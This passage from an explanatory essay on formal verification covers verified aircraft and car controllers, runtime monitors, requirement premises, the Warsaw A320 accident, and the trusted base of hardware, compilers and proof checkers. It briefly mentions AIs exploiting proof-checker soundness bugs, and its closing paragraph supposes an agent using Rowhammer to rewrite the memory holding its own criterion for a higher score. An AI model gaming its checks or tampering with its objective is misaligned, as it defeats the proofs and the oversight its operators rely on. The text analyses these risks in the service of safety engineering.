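4. Repeat this until no earlier positions remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is inactive. In the second case, the system with rounding is unsafe.
5. Replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If no collision occurs, make the grid finer and try again.

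The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the system caused the collision. The aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second, and the intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The aircraft had already moved off the intruder's line of flight. Given their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. After seven seconds the system advised a weak right turn, and it kept advising right turns until the aircraft had turned almost 90 degrees and was back in the intruder's path. After 61 seconds the two aircraft were 254 feet apart.

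Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again. They proved that the system with rounding was safe under this limit, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof doesn't cover the networks without rounding, and it rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. When they allowed speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system.

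Ordinary testing would have found some of these failures but could easily have missed others. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing, so most of those batches contained none.

The result shows that researchers could prove many sensible properties of the networks' advice while the system as a whole remained unsafe. The networks were an early prototype, so this is not evidence that aircraft now carry a faulty system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines one proposed remedy, which is to store some entries of the original table and consult them before the network. This can correct errors that the networks introduced, but not errors in the table.

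### Closed-loop verification today

Verification tools usually work forwards from a set of starting states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that calculating exactly which states a system can reach next is generally intractable if the system has a neural network and nonlinear motion. The tools therefore calculate a larger set that is guaranteed to contain all of those states, and repeat this for each time step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. If one does, the system may be able to reach that state, or the approximation may have added it.

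The controllers in these tests are still small. The benchmarks in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units and a network with three layers of 100 units that is checked over 20 time steps. Current language models are much larger, and a later section covers how far network verification scales.

A system such as cruise control should be safe however long the trip is, so a proof for a limited period is not enough. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit with an invariant. They start with a hybrid-system proof that covers a range of permitted actions, such as every acceleration that leaves a car room to stop. From it they derive a condition on each response of the controller, and they check that the network meets this condition in every state where the invariant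 holds. The check is open loop, but together with the hybrid-system proof it shows that the closed loop is safe for any length of time.

Researchers chose the early ACAS Xu properties because they seemed sensible, whereas Teuber and colleagues derive their condition from the physics.

They applied the method to eight networks, one for each previous advisory, that advise pilots to climb or descend. When the intruding aircraft was in level flight, two networks proved safe and six unsafe. In one failure, the previous advice was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The two safe networks also had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending. Their largest verified network had 270 units.

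In another experiment, the team trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but only verification revealed that it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could defeat it.

### Proving that a car is not to blame

Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight, but car designers cannot assume anything so simple about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and that it could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

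The three researchers, from the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a weaker guarantee called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

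The first rule requires a safe following distance, which extends the braking formula to a moving obstacle:

> d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. If the front car is stationary and a is zero, the formula is the same as the one for the wall.

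When the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds. The proof is by induction. The cars cannot collide without the gap first falling below d, and from that moment the required braking either restores a safe distance or stops the rear car in time. The same argument applies the next time the gap falls below d. A car that follows this rule therefore never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

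RSS offers two guarantees for traffic in general. If every road user follows the rules, no collisions occur. If only some do, a car that follows the rules may still be in an accident, but it will not be responsible.

The second guarantee depends heavily on the definition of responsibility. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), which gives a formal version of the argument, counts a car as responsible for an accident only if it broke the rules at the relevant time. It follows almost immediately that a car that obeys the rules is never responsible. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the framework, objects that the original theorem isn't rigorous because its principles of responsibility have no formal definition.

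People also want cars to avoid killing anyone, whoever is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light. A car with a green light is allowed to assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and can drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible.

Other objections concern the physics. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast found that the following-distance formula misses some collisions that happen while both cars are still braking. The original proof assumes in passing that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking, so that the gap is smallest at the start or once both have stopped. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the 2019 project.

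For example, suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 9 metres per second squared, while the front car travels at 20 and brakes at 4. If the rear car reacts instantly, both cars need 50 metres to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But if the gap is 5 metres, the rear car hits the front one after about 0.6 seconds. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula to cover such cases. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X to prove that a formal version of the rules prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

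The values of b and B are harder to establish, because braking depends on the tyres, the slope, brake wear and the patch of road under each wheel. Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake by at least 0.6 g (0.6 times the acceleration of gravity) and the front car by at most 1 g, the safe distance is about 40 metres. If the rear car may be on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, it is 695 metres. A car that always allowed for the worst case would have to keep that distance even on a dry summer road, which would make it impractical.

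Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off. A larger B makes the assumptions true more often but the driving more timid, and an infinite B would require a car to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the values. They also argue that demonstrating safety statistically instead is impractical. To show that a car causes fewer than one death in a billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

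This is a strong argument for explicit rules, since no proof can cover every possible behaviour of other drivers. But it does not support any particular value of b or B, and regulators cannot control how icy a road is. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow classes, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The proof then applies if the car has identified the right class, which it can do only with some probability.

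### Checking the model while the machine runs

ModelPlex, a method that Platzer describes, uses a hybrid-system proof to generate runtime monitors and proves that the monitors are correct. These monitors compare physical measurements with the equations in the proof, whereas the cruise-control monitor in Dennis's experiment checked signals from other software.

One kind of monitor checks the controller's actions before they reach the machinery, and blocks any that the proved model does not permit. In the braking example, it would let the car keep its speed only if the wall was at least vt + v²/2b metres away, and would otherwise apply the brakes. The controller could then be an unverified neural network. Teuber and colleagues check the same kind of condition, but in advance and for all inputs.

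Another kind checks the physics by comparing successive measurements, and it signals when the motion doesn't fit the equations. For the bouncing ball, it would detect that a real ball loses speed at each bounce. For the car, it would detect that the brakes are slowing it by 5 instead of 10.

These monitors use exact real numbers, which ordinary processors cannot handle efficiently, so another tool, VeriPhy, translates the monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot measure everything exactly.

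If the model is right but the controller makes a mistake, the monitor can fully restore the guarantee by switching to a safe action. If the model is wrong, the monitor can only detect the problem, and the warning may come too late. On the wet road, the car might first brake 45 metres from the wall when it needs 90 metres to stop. The monitor would correctly report that the brakes were too weak, but too late to prevent a crash.

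Like the cruise-control monitor, this one can miss a faulty sensor. If the sensor always added 20 metres to the distance, the readings would still shrink at the expected rate.

An early warning is much more useful. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could apply its brakes occasionally to test them. If the car in the example did this 200 metres from the wall and found that b was 5, the controller could increase its safe distance to 105 metres and still stop in time.

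## The premises that connect a proof to the world

The proofs about cars and aircraft depended on assumptions, for example that the brakes work at full strength or that the intruder flies straight. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a general account of such assumptions in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, and presented it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997).

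They distinguish the machine, which engineers are going to build, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine is meant to affect. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises their definitions of three kinds of statement:

- A requirement, R, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine.
- A domain assumption, W, describes the environment as it is regardless of what the machine does.
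- A specification, S, describes behaviour that engineers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement.

The engineers' task is to find a specification for which

> W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by logic from W and S, without any other knowledge of the environment.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the lift to come to a floor when someone presses the button there. But the control computer has no direct access to the lift car. It can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction, and read a sensor at each floor, so S can mention only the motor and the sensors. W has to supply the rest:

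- If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- A floor's sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and stops.

The specification, S, is to start the motor upwards, wait for the sensor at the right floor to come on, and switch the motor off at once. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car rises another 8 inches, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, and the requirement is met. If wear later lets the car coast for 12 inches, it will stop 3.75 inches above the floor. The program will still satisfy S, but W will be false.

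Jackson restricts S to what the machine can sense and do, so that programmers can implement it without knowing anything about lifts. The restriction also reveals requirements that no program could satisfy. For example, a customer might want the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed a button or left, so the customer would need different equipment.

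R and W also use everyday words, which can be vague. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and recommends building descriptions from a few terms that people can apply reliably. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the field, still cites Zave and Jackson for this advice.

### What a correctness proof compares

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. Nobody launched a counterattack.

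Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Engineers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that matters to them. A correctness proof compares the program with the specification without checking their shared model against the world, so it can succeed even if the model leaves out the moon.

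Smith would rather call the result "relative consistency" than correctness, because the specification may be wrong too. Suppose a programmer wants to factor a number C and specifies that the program must return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program returns −1 and −14.

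Simulation has the same limitation, since engineers build simulators from models. A machine can test its model by acting in the world, as when a robot arm uses force sensors to check whether a wheel is where the model predicts. Smith was writing about missile defence, which he hoped nobody would ever test realistically.

Smith's argument applies to every proof about a physical system, however carefully people have checked it. Some models can still be better than others, and Smith accepts that warehouse stock is easier to model than a negotiation. In Zave and Jackson's terms, a proof can use W as a premise but cannot establish that W is true.

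### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 carrying 70 people ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One crew member and one passenger died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the conditions under which each braking device would work after the crew had selected it:

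| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) | Both main landing gear legs are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main landing gear legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs are turning fast enough |

The conditions for deploying the spoilers and reversers tested whether the aircraft was on the ground, because using these devices in flight can be disastrous. Compressing a landing gear leg took a load of at least 6,300 kg.

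Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right to compensate for a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The extra speed gave the wings more lift, which kept weight off the landing gear, and the left leg did not register as being on the ground until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

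Meanwhile, the pilot tried the wheel brakes and selected full reverse thrust, but neither worked, and the crew could not override the conditions. Once the left leg was compressed, the spoilers and reversers began to operate, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

For the spoilers, the three statements are roughly as follows:

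- R: if the aircraft is on the runway and the crew has selected the spoilers, they extend.
- S: the spoilers extend if the crew has selected them and the sensors show that both legs are compressed or that the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
- W: if the aircraft is on the runway, the sensors show at least one of these things.

W was false for nine seconds. The investigators found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers behaved as their conditions required. A proof that the control logic satisfied S would therefore have been correct, but it would not have prevented the accident.

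The designers also relied on the converse of W, that the sensors never indicate a landing while the aircraft is in the air. A lower load threshold would have made W more reliable but could have made the converse less reliable, for instance when an aircraft bounces. "On the runway" is also ambiguous in the way Jackson warns about. It is unclear whether the phrase applies to an aircraft with only one main leg down, and the crew believed that both were down.

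The false premise was only one of the causes. The Main Commission mainly blamed the crew, who landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind above the permitted 10 knots, although they could still have aborted the landing. It also listed the braking conditions as a factor. After the left leg registered, the aircraft decelerated at an average of about 1.9 metres per second squared until the end of the runway. At that rate, an aircraft that began braking when the right leg touched down would have needed about 1,990 of the remaining 2,030 metres, so without the delay it might have stopped just before the end of the runway.

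In a discussion summarised by Peter Ladkin, the aviation software expert Peter Mellor uses the accident to argue that it is often pointless to ask whether a fault is in the software or the hardware, because engineers can divide the same function between them in different ways. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the mistake was an assumption about how aircraft land.

### The four premises for an agent

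A decision proof about an agent is even further from the world than a proof that a machine satisfies S. S concerns the signals the machine receives and sends, whereas a decision proof concerns the beliefs and criterion stored inside the agent. Connecting a decision proof to the world therefore also requires a guarantee that the signals lead to suitable beliefs.

Suppose engineers have proved that the program for the reservoir gate always picks the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs. The townspeople's requirement is that the town never floods. To get from the proof to the requirement, the engineers need four bridging premises:

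1. The proof is sound. Otherwise the program may not pick the best action even by its own criterion.
2. The machine executes the proved procedure. Otherwise the gate may receive a command that the program would never have chosen.
3. The world model is accurate enough. Here, this means that the forecast reaches at least 1/11 before every storm, and that opening the gate really does prevent a flood.
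4. The criterion matches what people want. If someone had entered −10 instead of −100 for a flood, the program would keep the gate closed until the probability of a storm reached 50%. It could pass the same proof and still flood the town after a forecast of 40%.

If all four are true, the gate is open whenever a storm comes, and the town stays dry. How accurate the forecasts must be depends on the requirement. Forecasts that give the right probabilities would still miss some storms, so they could support only a weaker requirement, such as that floods are rare.

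An outcome proof needs similar premises. The engineers supply the world model in the theorem, for example by assuming that a car's brakes slow it by at least 10 metres per second squared. The property they prove, such as "the car never hits the wall", replaces the criterion and may also differ from what people want.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives a similar list for proofs that a program is safe. An accepted proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if the proof checker is sound, the logical theory is consistent, and the definitions and the "schema" are adequate. The schema specifies what the symbols in the model stand for in the real system, such as which of a computer's connections count as inputs.

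| Premise for an agent | Kang and Kim's condition |
|---|---|
| The proof is sound | The checker is sound, and the theory is consistent |
| The machine executes the proved procedure | The schema is adequate |
| The world model is accurate enough | The schema is adequate |
| The criterion matches what people want | The definitions are adequate |

For a proof that a program never breaks a rule, the theory need only be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. A consistent theory can prove some false statements, but not a false safety claim of this kind. Suppose the theory proves that a program never breaks a rule, but the program does break it on some input after some number of steps. Anyone can confirm this by running the program for that long, and a theory with basic arithmetic can prove the result of any such finite calculation. The theory would then prove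 both that the program never breaks the rule and that it does, so it would be inconsistent.

Dividing the first premise in two is useful because its two parts have different remedies. Running a proof through a second checker helps if the first has a bug, but not if the theory both checkers use is inconsistent. Kang and Kim also point out that every proof in a theory depends on the same assumption of consistency, which mathematicians have studied for a century, whereas engineers must check the schema again for each deployed system.

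For agents, it is also better to divide the schema, because engineers can test a processor before they install it but cannot test next year's weather. Kang and Kim's list concerns programs in general, so it also has no separate condition for an agent's own beliefs.

### A bound on the chance of failure

If the requirement follows from the premises, it can fail only when at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

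> P(bad outcome) ≤ P(proof or execution fails) + P(world model is not accurate enough) + P(criterion is wrong)

For illustration, suppose these probabilities are 0.000001, 0.01 and 0.05, where the first covers both the proof and its execution. The bound is then 0.060001, or about 6%.

| Change | Bound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.060001 |
| Perfect proof and execution | 0.060000 |
| World model ten times less likely to be inadequate | 0.051001 |
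| Criterion ten times less likely to be wrong | 0.015001 |

The weakest premise contributes most to the bound. Removing every doubt about the proof and the machine lowers the bound by one in a million, while a better criterion lowers it by three quarters.

The bound doesn't require the premises to fail independently. If they did, the chance that at least one was false would be about 5.95%. Even if they don't, this chance is at least 5%, because the criterion alone has a 5% chance of being false. The chance of a bad outcome may be much lower, because a false premise doesn't always lead to one.

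The figures must also cover the same period. If 0.01 is the world model's chance of failing in any one year, it contributes up to 0.05 over five years. A fixed criterion is either right or wrong throughout, so it still contributes 0.05, and the total rises to about 0.1.

Real figures are hard to get, especially for the criterion. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, the largest terms are probably the ones that a proof doesn't reduce.

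### Whether a conditional proof is worth having

One objection is that such a proof is of little use. If the criterion has a 5% chance of being wrong, it hardly matters that the proof has only a one-in-a-million chance of being unsound. The proof may even do harm if people hear that a system is "proven correct" and stop looking for other problems. Smith calls this use of "correct" "somewhere between misleading and immoral", and regards a proof as at best a supplement to experience with the system in use.

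One reply is that a proof removes a source of error that may have been large. Suppose an unproved program has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous bug. With the other figures unchanged, a proof lowers the bound from about 16% to about 6%. The proof's value depends on how likely the program was to be wrong, so it would make little difference if careful testing had already reduced the chance of such a bug to 0.1%.

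A proof also shows where the remaining risk is. Kang and Kim argue that without one, each new system depends on a new safety claim supported only by tests. With a proof, the risk moves to their four conditions, which people can examine separately. Smith concedes that trying to write a proof often uncovers mistakes because it forces engineers to make their model explicit.

The Warsaw accident supports this reply. Someone who read the premise "if the aircraft is on the runway, both main legs are compressed or the wheels on both are turning fast" could have asked what happens when a pilot banks into a crosswind and lands on one leg, and engineers could have investigated that before the aircraft carried passengers.

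However, the bound covers only the premises someone has written down. A proof checker helps by rejecting a formal derivation of R from W and S if a necessary premise is missing, but it cannot detect something the model leaves out altogether. If the designers of the 1960 warning system had defined a missile as anything that returns a strong radar signal, they could have derived their requirement without mentioning the moon.

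## When the hardware or software departs from the proof

The decision proof for the reservoir gate is about a rule that holds the water when the probability of a storm is below 1/11 and opens the gate otherwise. To run the rule, a programmer writes it as source code, a compiler translates the code into instructions, and a processor carries them out. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running machine but that nobody has proved correct.

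| Layer | What the engineers assume | How the gate could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | It contains the rule they proved | The programmer types > instead of < |
| Compiler | The instructions do what the source code means | The comparison with 1/11 gives the wrong answer |
| Operating system | It runs the controller on time and protects its data | Another program overwrites the forecast |
| Processor | Every instruction gives the right result | A faulty circuit miscalculates |
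| Memory | A stored number stays the same until the program changes it | A stored 20% becomes 4% |
| Sensors | They send correct readings | A blocked rain gauge reports a dry night |
| Actuators | They carry out every command | The gate's motor jams |

A single wrong bit can cause the failure in the memory row. A computer stores 20 as 10100 in binary. If a fault flips the first digit, the memory holds 00100, which is 4. The controller then follows the proved rule for a 4% forecast and keeps the gate closed.

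### What seL4's developers assume

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system. It controls which programs may use which parts of memory, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. Its developers proved that its source code, written in the language C, meets its specification. For some types of processor, an automatic tool extends the proof to the compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

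seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good model for describing a trusted base. It includes these assumptions:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written by hand for ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel properly.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
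- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.
- The developers have identified every condition that the kernel must meet for its own memory to behave normally.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. One program can sometimes learn about another's data from how long an operation takes, and the model doesn't cover timing. The proof that the kernel functions correctly doesn't depend on this assumption. Only the proof that secrets do not leak does, and it therefore applies only to the channels in the model.

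They also assume that their logic is consistent and that their proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, checked the proof correctly. They consider the assumptions about code and hardware "much more likely to cause problems".

An engineer who ran the gate controller on seL4 would have a proof for much of the operating-system row in the table, but would still need evidence for the other rows.

### Bugs around verified code

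seL4's developers have good reason to check the compiled instructions, because ordinary compilers can mistranslate programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong.

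In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a popular compiler, mistranslated a function that tested whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled function returned true. A similar bug could affect the controller's comparison with 1/11.

The researchers also tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found six mistranslations in the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not yet cover. Two further bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Another program in the tool chain caught the oversized numbers.

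"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports 79 bugs in GCC, 49 of them in its middle stages, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs reported elsewhere in CompCert by extending the proof to more of the compiler. About six processor-years of testing found no mistranslations in the version then under development.

A compiler can also remove a safety check without having a bug. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, and compilers may assume that programs never perform them. Yang and colleagues mention that programmers at Google introduced such an operation during a routine rewrite, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that does nothing. A proof about source code therefore has to rule out undefined operations.

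In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved incorrect programs |
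| Specifications and test conditions | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Many of the 11 bugs arose because the proof assumed something that the neighbouring code did not provide. For example, the proof for one system assumed a reliable network, but the code sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

The bug in the verification tool was worse, because it could have invalidated any proof. One system came with a theorem prover built for 64-bit computers and libraries built for 32-bit computers, so the prover crashed when it started. The tool that ran the prover stopped reading its output at a line that reported no errors, just before the line about the crash, so it approved every program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

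Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search, looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, and found none. They found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. Even so, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

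More recent cases are similar. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original data. In 2026 another AI agent ran 105 million tests on lean-zip and found no memory errors in the program's own code.

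It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the program. The file gave a false, enormous size for its contents, and the part of lean-zip that reads such sizes had no proof. The agent also found a flaw in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the request, which pushed the total past the largest number it could store and wrapped it round to about 23 bytes. The program could then write far beyond the space it had received. Lean-zip's proof could not have revealed this flaw, because it assumed that the runtime worked.

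In cryptography, there is a dispute over what "verified" covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in software used by the messaging service Signal. Cryspen replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", as quoted in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

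By March, Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), had also reported mistakes in formal specifications, unproven axioms, and false proofs that the build system accepted because it did not check proofs by default. Cryspen acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that HACL*, an older verified library, has had several bugs in nine years of use. A bug's location matters for judging the proof, but makes no difference to a user who cannot decrypt a message.

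### Faulty processors, flipped bits and leaks

A processor can give a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they had found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. In a 2023 study of more than a million processors at Alibaba, about 3.6 in every 10,000 were faulty. A faulty processor may make mistakes only on certain instructions or at certain temperatures, so it can pass ordinary tests.

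At Alibaba's rate, a single gate controller would have a 0.036% chance of having a faulty processor. If faults are independent, the chance of at least one faulty processor rises to about 97% for an agent that runs on 10,000 of them. The problem also occurs in AI training, where Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in a 54-day period of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption.

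A program can sometimes change data in memory that it has no permission to write. In an attack called Rowhammer, it reads the same rows of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. In a 2014 paper, researchers reported such flips in 110 of 129 memory modules. In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google produced them in all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules they tested, which came from one manufacturer, and took control of a computer in as little as 109 seconds. A proof that an operating system keeps programs apart does not prevent this, because it assumes that reading one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged.

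Other attacks only extract information. The cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. Engineers call an unintended source of information like this a side channel. Security proofs usually treated encryption as a function with inputs and outputs, and left out how long it took to compute.

Speculative execution creates side channels inside the processor. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in its caches, which another program can detect by timing its own access to memory. Researchers revealed the first major attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018. In 2025, a team at ETH Zurich used another such attack to read more than 5,000 bytes of protected memory a second on Intel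 processors. A leak could reveal the password that lets an operator override the gate controller's choices, although the leak itself doesn't change them.

### What redundancy can guarantee

Engineers often deal with hardware faults by adding spare parts or spare data. Suppose three computers run the gate controller and a simple circuit follows the majority. If each computer independently has a probability p of making the wrong choice, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

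> P(wrong majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three copies of a system each fail independently one time in a thousand, their majority vote is wrong about three times in a million. Adding a one-in-100,000 chance that a power surge damages all three raises the total to about 13 in a million, most of it from the surge. Redundancy also doesn't protect against a programming mistake that all three copies share, and the circuit that counts the votes may itself fail.

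Error-correcting memory commonly stores eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data, which let the hardware correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Three or more flips may go unnoticed or lead to a wrong correction. A 2009 study of Google's servers found that about 1.3% of machines a year had memory errors that the hardware could not correct.

Engineers can prove that the memory returns the right data if at most one bit flips, but they can only estimate from measurements how likely that condition is to hold. The guarantee for the whole machine is therefore probabilistic, even though the theorem about the code is certain. Rowhammer makes the estimate less reliable, since an attacker can choose which bits to disturb.

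### Mistakes in the proof

Proofs can be faulty too. OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages, came with a security proof in 2004 and later became an international standard. In 2018, cryptographers discovered that an attacker could forge messages, and traced the problem to a mistake in the proof, which people had written and checked without a proof assistant.

AI systems make such mistakes too. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but according to Xena, none of the three manuscripts came with Lean code.

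For a paper with Lean code, the remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. One of OpenAI's papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper, which Xena still considers impressive.

A small checker such as Lean's kernel tests every step of a proof, so a bug in the much larger programs that search for proofs cannot make it accept a false one. A second checker guards against bugs in the first, but it gives much less protection against someone who is trying to cheat. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) shows that the bug that let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could also be used to prove that 0 = 1. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, wrote a false proof that exploited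 it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, so both programs accepted the result (*Lean 4.32.2*, Lean FRO, 2026).

If each of two checkers accepts a random bad proof one time in a thousand, and their bugs are unrelated, both will accept the same bad proof about one time in a million. This calculation does not apply to a proof designed to fool both. Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless someone asked it to. Still, an engineer who accepts proofs from a capable AI should prefer a checker that is itself proved correct, such as con-leche, to several unproved ones.

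### How serious the risk is

The earlier bound on the chance of a bad outcome used an illustrative one-in-a-million chance that the proof or its execution fails, which looks optimistic given these cases. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the bound rises from about 6% to 6.1%, and nearly all of it still comes from the 1% chance of an inadequate world model and the 5% chance of a wrong criterion.

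Engineers also have better ways to deal with this premise. They can test a computer before they install it and replace it if it fails. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Many failures are also easy to notice. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could crash a server, and engineers can prepare for a crash, for instance by making the gate open when the controller stops responding. For an ordinary controller, this premise is usually the least worrying part of the argument, provided that someone has tested the code that the proof doesn't cover.

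The comparison changes if the agent can affect its own hardware. Suppose the gate's computer is in a hut below the dam, and opening the gate floods the hut. The controller's utilities do not include the hut, so it may open the gate and destroy its own circuits while still satisfying its decision proof. A more capable agent that can run programs on its own computer might use something like Rowhammer to change the memory that holds its criterion, if it found through its search that this led to a higher score.

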